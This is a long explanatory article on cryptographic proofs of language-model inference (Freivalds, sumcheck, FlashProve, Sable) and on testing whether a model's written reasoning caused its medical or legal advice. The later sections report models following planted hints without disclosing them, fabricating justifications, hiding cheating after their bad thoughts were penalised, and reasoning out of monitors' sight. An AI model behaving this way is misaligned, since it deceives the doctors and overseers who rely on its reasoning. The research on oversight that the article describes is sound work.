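Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines every row of one table of numbers with every column of another. For example:

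A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The 50 is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Suppose a server has done this multiplication and sends the result, C, to a client who doesn't want to repeat it. The client picks some random numbers, say v = (1, 2), and does three small calculations:

1. Bv = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
2. A(Bv) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
3. Cv = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

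The results of steps 2 and 3 match, as they must if C is correct. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, step 3 would give 145 instead of 143. The client saves no work with matrices this small, but with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

The client chooses v only after the server has sent C, because a server that knew v in advance could change 43 to 45 and 50 to 49, and step 3 would still give 45 + 98 = 143. If the client draws each number in v at random from N possibilities, a wrong result passes with a probability of at most 1/N. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in the 1970s, and much of the newer work extends the idea that one random check can expose an error anywhere in a large calculation.

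### Sumcheck

Freivalds's check requires the client to have both matrices, one of which may contain the provider's secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, from around 1990, removes that requirement. It reduces a claim about the sum of very many numbers to a claim about a single value.

Take the four numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 18. The prover, here the provider, writes them as the values of one formula:

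g(a, b) = 2 + 3a + b + 2ab

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 gives the four numbers back: g(0, 0) = 2, g(0, 1) = 3, g(1, 0) = 5 and g(1, 1) = 8. The prover claims that the total is 18, and the verifier tests the claim as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values for b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a open, which gives s(a) = 5 + 8a. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 5 + 13 = 18.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 3, and calculates s(3) = 29.
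3. The prover sends the formula with a = 3 filled in, which is 11 + 7b. The verifier checks that its values for b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 29, and they do, since 11 + 18 = 29.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 4, and calculates 11 + 28 = 39. It compares this with the true value of g(3, 4), which is also 39.

A prover that claimed a total of 19 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 6 + 7a, which agrees with the true formula only at a = 1. For any other a, the prover has to defend another false number, here 27 instead of 29, and the verifier will almost certainly catch it in step 4. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and the verifier can test the whole product with one sumcheck by choosing the row and column at random as well.

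In step 4 the verifier needs one value that depends on the weights, and it gets this value from the commitment. In Sable, the prover uses an error-correcting code to expand the weights into a list twice as long, so that changing even one weight changes at least half of the list. The prover then hashes the list into a Merkle tree, which is also used to seal logs, and the verifier checks random positions in it.

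In a real proof, the prover derives each "random" number itself, by hashing everything it has produced so far, instead of receiving it from the verifier. It therefore cannot know a question before it has fixed the previous answer. Because the two sides don't need to communicate, the whole exchange fits in a file that a court could check years later. A forger can still try many variations in private, so the chance of success must be tiny. Solberg puts it at about 1 in 10³¹ per attempt for Sable, counting a small puzzle that slows each attempt down. This figure assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfect source of random numbers.

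FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, which the latest news about elliptic curves and lattices does not affect. The older zkLLM uses commitments based on elliptic curves, so its proofs would be a riskier choice for a medical archive that has to last for decades.

### Lookup tables

Models also use operations that are hard to express with sums and products, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table that lists each permitted input with its rounded output. The prover must then prove that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

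It would take too long to search the table for each pair. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which encodes each pair as a number and compares two sums:

Σ 1/(Z − a_i) = Σ m(t)/(Z − t)

The left side has one term for every lookup a_i, and the right side has one for every table entry t, where m(t) is the number of times the prover used that entry. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. Both sides are then 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). If the prover had used a 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal. Comparing them at one random value of Z would almost certainly reveal the difference.

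This method can fail because proof systems keep numbers small by calculating modulo a prime number p, as a clock calculates modulo 12. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion. If a prover used the same false value exactly p times, its terms would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the sum would not reveal the forgery. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, enough to make this possible. Solberg prevents it by splitting the lookups into groups of about a billion, each too small for the terms to cancel.

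### Why the model has to become an integer model

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result for each input, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give different results on different runs. Developers therefore rewrite the model to use integers, and the proof applies to this integer version, not the original model.

Sable rounds each weight to a whole number from −127 to 127 and records the scale separately as a power of two. It treats the numbers that pass between layers similarly, and uses a fixed rule for all rounding. Sampling is also exact. The program rounds each token's probability to a whole number of small units, then uses a number derived from the seed to pick one of the units. As a result, a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely token can never appear. This is probably harmless in a dose recommendation, but it makes the integer model behave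 slightly differently from the original even before any other rounding.

The clock arithmetic can also let false calculations pass the check. Modulo 7, the numbers 9 and 2 are the same, so a prover could claim that 3 × 3 = 2. Every number in the model therefore needs a limit that keeps it from wrapping around the clock. When Solberg removed one of these limits from both prover and verifier as a test, the verifier accepted a forged calculation that it had previously rejected. Hundreds of such details affect how reliable a provider's "cryptographic proofs" are, so a hospital can't judge the proofs without an expert.

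### How the cost came down

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights, plus a one-time 986 seconds to commit to the model. This showed that a proof for a real language model was possible, though the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Later systems tried to divide the proving among several machines. NanoZK proves each layer of a model separately, so machines can work on different layers at the same time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 1,855 tokens per minute using several machines, with proofs that take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Proving speeds are hard to compare because they depend on model size, the number of machines and how much of the computation the proof covers. A buyer should ask for measurements on the model that will give the advice, since a projection from a much smaller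 model leaves out problems such as running out of memory.

Proving speed has improved especially quickly for the largest models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. FlashProve takes about a minute to prove a similar amount of text from the same model. Attestable, a company that has not published its code, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model.

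### FlashProve and Sable

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November with collaborators at several universities and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for it: routing services may swap models, and attackers may change the text in transit. Sable comes from Solberg at the company MoonMath.ai.

The table compares FlashProve with Sable's main test, using figures from Solberg, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a method that needs less computation and is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name.

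| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights |
| Text in one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens in the main test, 16,384 at most |
| Proving time on one GPU | 59 seconds for one proof, 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
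| Answer tokens checked | One by default | All |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

Proving an answer takes far more computation than generating it. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as the serving program vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Sable's proof takes 50 times as long as running its own integer model, or about 90 times as long as running the original model on a fast commercial-style set-up. The second figure is the fairer comparison with FlashProve's, so the two systems have a similar overhead. The cost in money is still small because generating an answer costs very little. Solberg calculates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

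FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second counts all the text in the 1,024-token window, most of which may be the prompt. By default, each proof checks only the next token after that text, so a batch of 24 proofs takes 223 seconds to confirm 24 tokens of advice.

Proving a single token could still be useful if the verifier chooses which one. The hospital could put the question and the answer up to "start with the" in the context window and ask for proof that the next token is "reduced". But the proof would not show that the model wrote the earlier words of the answer. If the provider had inserted "because her kidneys have recovered" by hand just before that point, the genuine model might well continue with "standard", and the proof of that token would be valid.

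FlashProve also has an option that checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this option makes no measurable difference to speed. The check accepts tokens other than the model's top choice. It would still catch a provider that swapped in a much worse model, but it might accept either of two doses that the model scored almost equally.

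This tolerance is needed because a reply can fail an exact match even when nobody has cheated. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model. According to Ticong, none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Even if two versions of a model agree on 99% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, they will agree throughout a 300-token answer only about 5% of the time. This means a provider can't answer patients with its usual software and attach a strict proof later, so it has to serve the integer model itself.

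FlashProve's developers proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that the protocol accepts true claims, rejects false ones and hides the weights. These results cover the protocol and a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that clients would use agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof, but it has no such guarantee. According to Help Net Security, the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights. Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype, and Ticong found no announced plan to use it in the commercial Claude services.

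### Why Sable suits only open-weight models

Sable's proof covers more of what a hospital cares about, including the whole reply, the random draws and the stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because a provider could otherwise cut an answer short. Suppose the model wrote "Start with the reduced dose, but repeat the kidney test first." Without the last six words, the advice could be dangerous, even though every remaining token came from the model. Sable's verifier would reject the shortened reply, while FlashProve's would accept it.

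The price is secrecy. Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. After T proofs, a client who keeps them all holds, on average, this share of the encoded list:

1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

The list is twice as long as it needs to be, so half of it is enough to work out every weight. About 19,000 proofs reveal that much, so a hospital system that gives 10,000 answers a day would expose the whole model in two days. This does not matter for an open-weight model, but no company with a closed model could use Sable as it stands.

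Proving four 4,096-token requests together costs 4.4 cents per request, compared with 6.4 cents when each is proved separately. However, the verifier needs every prompt in the batch, which may include patient data, and sees some of the model's intermediate numbers for each. Solberg therefore advises against combining different clients' requests unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to see all of them. Without such an auditor, a provider that serves several hospitals would have to batch each hospital's requests separately.

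A planned extra layer would prove that the verifier accepts the main proof, hide the weights, and shrink the file. Solberg has built only parts of it so far.

### What the integer model loses

The proof covers the integer model, so that model's accuracy matters more to a patient than the original's. Solberg tested three pairs of integer and original models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes medicine and law, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Agreement is the share of positions in ordinary text at which both models in a pair give the highest probability to the same next token.

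| Model | Agreement | MMLU, original | MMLU, integer | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

Making the computation provable lowers the score by one or two points, but more answers change than that drop suggests. On the mathematics problems, the original Qwen3-32B solved 54 that the integer model missed, and the integer model solved 31 that the original missed. A hospital that had tested only the original would therefore not know which patients would get different advice from the integer model.

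Rounding is most likely to change answers that the original model chose by a small margin. Solberg compared how far the three models scored their chosen answers on MMLU above the alternatives, and found that rounding shifted this margin by about the same amount in each. Qwen3 had smaller margins to begin with, so the same shift changed more of its answers. If a model scores the reduced dose only slightly above the alternative, rounding may be enough to reverse the recommendation.

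Rounding also changed how Qwen3-32B wrote its answers. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Those step-by-step answers were right less often than the integer version's direct ones. Anyone who plans to use the written reasoning as evidence should test the integer model's reasoning too.

Exact arithmetic does not have to reduce accuracy this much. An ordinary 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original on 95.5% of tokens and lost only 0.2 points on MMLU. Solberg traced about a third of Sable's gap on that model, measured by how well the model predicts text, to one step, which compares each token with earlier ones. Making this step more precise would increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. That seems worthwhile for medical advice, since it would add only about two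 cents to the cost of the shorter proof.

FlashProve's developers have done less testing. According to Solberg, they ran no exam-style tests, and they found that the integer model's top token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A valid proof shows that the model behind a commitment produced an answer. Someone still has to check which model that is. With an open-weight model, the hospital's expert can download the weights, convert them with the published program and recompute the commitment. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can do this. The company could commit to a cheap model, label it as an expensive one and still produce a valid proof for every answer. Solberg insists that clients must never get the commitment from the server, and proposes a public registry.

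The hospital can partly solve this problem by asking for a proof with every answer in its own tests. A matching commitment in a later proof then shows that the answer came from the tested model, as with an attested test score. Anthropic has a similar use in mind for independent evaluators, who could confirm that the public gets the model they tested. But FlashProve's commitment has to be renewed after about 16 million requests, and the hospital would then need evidence that the new commitment is to the same weights.

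The verifier also has to know the whole prompt. In Sable, if the provider adds hidden instructions to the doctor's question and proves the answer to the combined text, the proof fails when checked against the question alone. This protects the doctor, but it forces the provider to disclose instructions it may regard as a trade secret. Song is trying to avoid this trade-off with a system that hides the instructions as well as the weights.

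Retrieved documents and tool results enter the prompt as plain text, and the proof does not check whether that text is current, correct or about the right patient. Many products call a model several times for one recommendation, for example to choose a search term, read the results and then write the advice. Each call needs its own proof, and the verifier has to check that the output of one call is the input of the next. Otherwise the provider could submit valid proofs of three unrelated calls.

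Nor does a proof replace the complete log that guards against selective reporting, or a test of the advice against real cases.

### What is feasible for one consultation

Suppose a doctor's request is 3,000 tokens long, including a summary of the patient's notes and part of the prescribing information, and the answer is 1,000. That fits in one Sable proof. The doctor could read the answer at once, and the proof would be ready about a minute and a half later. At 10,000 such answers a day, the provider would need about eleven GPUs to generate the proofs, costing roughly $640 a day. A large hospital group could afford this. Storing the proofs would be more troublesome, because they would fill about 1.4 terabytes a day.

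The provider can wait to make a proof until an answer is disputed. The integer model always gives the same output under the same conditions, so a provider that keeps the generation record and the weights can prove years later, for a few cents, how it generated the answer. If it had secretly used another model, it almost certainly couldn't produce the proof. The hospital should still ask for proofs of some randomly chosen answers from the start, to find out early whether the provider can supply them.

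With an open-weight model, however, the hospital may not need a proof. An auditor with a suitable GPU can rerun the integer model on the recorded text in about two seconds and should get exactly the same answer, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds. The proof mainly helps people who have neither a GPU nor the weights, such as a patient's lawyer. For everyone else, the integer model may be the more useful part of Sable, because it removes the numerical noise that makes ordinary reruns hard to judge.

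Proofs matter more for closed models, but the tools for them are less ready. FlashProve hides the weights, but its window of 1,024 tokens holds only about 750 words of English. That is enough for a short question with one kidney result and one dosing rule, but not for a full set of notes or a long statute. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights for each token, and the client must either accept the looser check or ask for many separate proofs. For a closed model used in a hospital today, attestation covers longer texts with a few percent of overhead, if the hospital trusts the chip maker and whoever has access to the server.

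Several groups are trying to avoid the heavy computation that a full proof requires. In *Maverick*, the client hands the matrix multiplications to the server and checks the results as they arrive. The server does no work beyond running the model, and the client needs about 7 GB of memory for Llama 4. But the client has to take part while the model is writing, and a check that depends on one client's secret random numbers would probably not convince a court afterwards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only a random sample of the computation, which gives less certainty but cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Like other random checks, it could miss one altered digit in a dose.

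Song has the most ambitious aim, to prove answers from a provider's ordinary floating-point software without changing it. If this worked at full scale, hospitals would not have to accept a less accurate integer model. In calibration runs with five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic, and the verifier caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tried. But the main complete proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds. The argument that the proof reveals nothing about the weights is also unfinished. The work on a 30-billion-weight model covered one part of the computation and used public weights.

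*AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verification, judges that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It also notes that developers themselves have reason to want such proofs, which would reveal tampering by insiders. The workshop's judgement is fair for an open-weight model and a consultation of a few thousand tokens. A law firm that sends a closed model a 50-page contract will have to wait for better methods or settle for hardware attestation. The firm can ask the provider to publish a commitment to the weights now, because without one no later proof could show which model gave today's advice.

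## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the recommendation

A proof of inference, an attested record or a deterministic rerun can show that the model wrote the reasoning that came with its recommendation, but not that the reasoning led to the recommendation. Suppose a model writes that it recommended a reduced dose because the patient's kidneys work poorly, when it actually did so because the doctor's question mentioned that colleagues usually prescribe that dose. The proof is valid, but the explanation misleads the doctor, and the next patient may get the reduced dose despite having healthy kidneys.

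This can happen because the model can generate the dose directly from the question, without using the paragraph it has just written. It may even have determined the dose internally before it began writing that paragraph.

In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) favour treating faithfulness, the match between written reasoning and what caused the answer, as a matter of degree because a strict pass or fail would be unrealistic. They also distinguish it from correctness. An explanation can be correct and complete but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, or it can accurately report a bad reason that the model did use.

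### Four ways to test it

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one thing and checking what else changes. The blood thinner apixaban is a good example because its dosing rule is simple. Under the US prescribing information, patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, take 2.5 mg twice a day instead of 5 mg if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. An 83-year-old who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.8 mg/dL should therefore get the reduced dose.

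| Test | Example | Suspicious result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Add "I think she needs the standard dose" to the question | The dose changes and the reasoning does not mention the remark | The remark shaped the reasoning, although the text does not name it |
| Corrupt or delete a step | Change 1.8 to 1.1 in the reasoning and let the model continue | The dose stays the same | The model noticed the error, because the question still gives 1.8 |
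| Change a fact | Change 1.8 to 1.1 in the question | The reasoning still blames the kidneys | None here, but many other facts do not affect the dose |
| Leave out the reasoning | Ask for the dose alone | The model does just as well | The question is easy |

All four are interventions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues add two other kinds of test. Roughly, process tests check whether a reader can tell from the reasoning which method the model used, and outcome-property tests check whether a reader can tell if the output has some property, such as a hidden flaw. These tests measure monitorability, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour. Reasoning can help a reader detect that behaviour without fully explaining what caused the answer.

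The result of any of these tests can be due to chance. If a model recommends the reduced dose 60% of the time and the standard dose otherwise, two runs will disagree 48% of the time even if the tester changes nothing. The tester therefore needs many runs with and without the change. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases where noise dominates.

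The tester also needs the model that gave the advice. With an open-weight model, a faithfulness test is much like a re-execution check, except that the tester deliberately changes one thing. Services that host closed models usually don't let customers edit the reasoning partway through an answer, so outsiders can change only the question.

### What the first studies found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant cues could change a model's answers without its explanations mentioning them. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the correct option always came first. That same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly between tasks.

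Models trained to reason at length also often leave out of their written reasoning information that influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two such models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often made up justifications for those answers.

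These percentages may make the reasoning look worse than it is. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. But a doctor who wants to know why the model chose a dose would still want to see the hint.

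### An audit of medical reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical test, reported in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They gave 14 models questions from four medical benchmarks and generated about 364,000 answers, most of them after altering the question or the reasoning. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question about prevention, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

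For 11 open-weight models, they compared the reasoning and the answer after changing a patient's age or sex, reversing the severity of a condition or negating a finding. The 10,615 altered questions led to these results:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure that Xu and colleagues emphasise is hard to interpret, because two doctors who reviewed 197 of the altered questions found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a short explanation may leave out a fact that makes no difference. For example, a drug that prevents altitude sickness in a woman probably also prevents it in a man, so the explanation may leave out the patient's sex.

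In 85% of the cases where a model changed its answer, its reasoning didn't mention the altered fact, so a doctor reading it would not have known what changed the answer. The share is still 85% without the two models that changed their answers most often. The two doctors reviewed 75 altered questions on which a model had changed its answer, and both judged the change harmful in 10 of them. In one, a model no longer classed a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent after the researchers altered the patient's age or sex.

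Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, swapping two steps or inserting an irrelevant sentence, then let the model finish. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its original level for 11 of the 14 models. In another test, nine open models did about as well when they answered without reasoning, with a median gain of 0.4 points.

These two results suggest that the reasoning contributed little, but they have other possible explanations. The question remained intact, so a model could have solved the problem without using the damaged reasoning. Average accuracy can also hide changes, because a newly wrong answer and a newly right one cancel out. Many exam questions also test memory, so a model can answer them without reasoning, for example by recalling which drug prevents mountain sickness.

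The 11 open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and most were at least a generation old. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers had stored only the answers, so the 72.9% does not measure the reasoning of commercial models. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" for reasoning that does not cause the answer. Unlike "unfaithful", the word does not imply that the text misdescribes what caused the answer.

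### Three commercial models and a wrong hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One experiment added a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
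|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler admissions. They also asked for only two to four sentences of explanation and did not test any longer reasoning that the models kept hidden.

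A doctor can give such a hint by accident, for example by asking, "I was going to start her on 5 mg, is that right?" The explanation may not show that this remark determined the recommendation, but a complete generation record will include the remark. An auditor can then rerun the question without it.

Models no longer seem to choose an answer just because its position matches that of the correct answers in the worked examples. When Afolabi and colleagues put the correct answer in position B in every worked example, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

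People without medical training may not notice weak explanations. In another part of the study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 real patient questions. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

### Does a removable step have to be fake?

The same study is the source of the often-repeated claim that only about a tenth of reasoning steps individually affect the answer. Each model gave up to five steps and supported each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation in the question and asked again. About 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. Jiang and colleagues wrongly describe the test as deleting reasoning steps one at a time.

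Hiding the evidence a model cited tests whether its answer depended on that evidence. The answer often stayed the same, and the published example shows why. The researchers hid the words "recurrent bacterial infections" in a question about a baby, but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing a passage helped more often than it harmed, but their own figures show the opposite. For GPT-5, hiding a passage made 5% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 31% of the wrong ones. Because there were 92 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, that is about 4.6 answers made wrong and 2.5 corrected per 100 questions. The same calculation gives 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini, and 9.5 and 2.0 for Claude. The study gives two figures for Claude's loss of accuracy, 1 point in the text and 8 points in an appendix,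 and only the larger one fits these rates. The cited evidence therefore helped the models, though they could do without most individual passages.

A program may have used a step to reach its recommendation even if removing that step would not change the recommendation. Suppose the apixaban patient weighs 55 kg instead of 72, so that she meets all three conditions. Hiding any one of them leaves two, so the dose stays the same. A test that removes one fact at a time would label all three irrelevant, even if the program sets the dose by counting them. Jiang and colleagues likewise object that such a test cannot tell an unnecessary step from one that repeats what other steps already establish.

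The tester can address this by hiding facts in combination. If the tester hides any two of the three, the dose should change. But five steps have 31 combinations and 20 steps have more than a million, so the tester can try only a sample when the reasoning is long. Redundancy also doesn't explain why a model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, or why it discussed an acute illness when the question concerned a chronic one.

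Written reasoning can influence an answer without describing the model's reasons, so showing that a change to the reasoning changes the answer does not show that the reasoning is faithful. A model tends to continue whatever text it has, so writing "she needs the standard dose" into its reasoning may well lead it to recommend the standard dose. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which the reasoning failed to reveal what mattered even though the model needed it to reach the answer.

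### Legal reasoning

Published tests of this kind on legal reasoning seem to be rare. The closest is the study by Sadhu and colleagues described in the first section, in which verdicts often stayed the same when the relevant legal authority was swapped. An unchanged verdict is even easier to excuse in law than in medicine, because lawyers deliberately offer alternative grounds for the same conclusion. A dismissal may be unlawful both because the employer skipped a required hearing and because the real reason was discrimination. Removing one ground should then leave the conclusion unchanged.

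Filing deadlines are easier to test because it's usually possible to work out exactly how a change should affect the answer. A law firm could move the date on the dismissal letter by a week and check that the deadline moves by a week, allowing for weekends and holidays. It could change the period in the retrieved statute from three months to four and see whether the answer is based on the text or the model's memory. Changing the employee's job title should normally make no difference. A firm could run a few dozen such tests in an afternoon, without access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning.

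### Frontier models need to write less down

Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out their steps. This weakens one argument for relying on written reasoning, which is that a model that can't solve a problem without writing out steps has to reason where people can read it. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In the institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

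A doctor can apply the apixaban dosing rule in well under a minute. A current frontier model can probably apply it without writing out any steps, so it may not need the reasoning it writes to reach the dose. The same is true of most filing deadlines.

An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues), covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, it found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attribute this to design choices, training methods, efforts to save computing power and the models' growing ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run, which may be worth it for medical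 advice.

Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to change how it wrote its reasoning, did so 60.9% of the time for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The rates for two earlier models were 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures do not show that the model deceives anyone unprompted, and OpenAI found that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. But a vendor could write hidden instructions telling the model to prefer one manufacturer's drug and to leave that preference out of its reasoning. Such instructions would have had little effect on GPT-5.5's reasoning but might work now, which is another reason to include the system instructions in the generation record.

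Giving a reviewer the written reasoning can make it miss more problems. Exame describes a simulation by the UK institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's report gives neither a reason for the difference nor the number of logs compared. In other experiments the reasoning helped monitors find problems, so a hospital that uses one model to review another's advice should test the reviewer both with and without the reasoning.

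### How training changes the text

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by trying to improve it. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a March 2025 OpenAI study in which a model often wrote that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

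A medical vendor could cause the same problem with good intentions. Suppose it rewards the model for explanations that doctors rate highly, and doctors like explanations that cite the kidney result. The model may learn to cite that result whether or not it affected the recommendation. Vendors should therefore say whether they trained on the content of the reasoning, and repeat the faithfulness tests after each round of training.

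Training models to reason more briefly, which saves money, has mixed effects. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness mostly got worse. Monitorability mostly held steady, and the models reported biasing influences about as often as before. Where monitorability did fall, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its final length. The faithfulness measure is more useful to a doctor, because it shows how well the reasoning would help them predict what the model would recommend if, for example, the patient's creatinine were slightly lower.

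*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra round of training that largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it and improved it in models that had not. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one. But better monitorability does not guarantee that each explanation is faithful, and the experiments did not concern medical or legal advice.

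### When the provider shows only a summary

Companies with closed models often hide the full reasoning and show customers a model-written summary instead, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full reasoning. Official testers may face limits too. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

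When a provider hides the model's reasoning and shows a summary, the summary may not reflect the reasoning, which itself may not reflect what caused the answer. If a hint changes the recommended dose and the summary doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the hidden reasoning mentioned it. The summary is also generated in a separate step, so a proof of how the answer was generated doesn't cover the summary unless the provider proves that step too.

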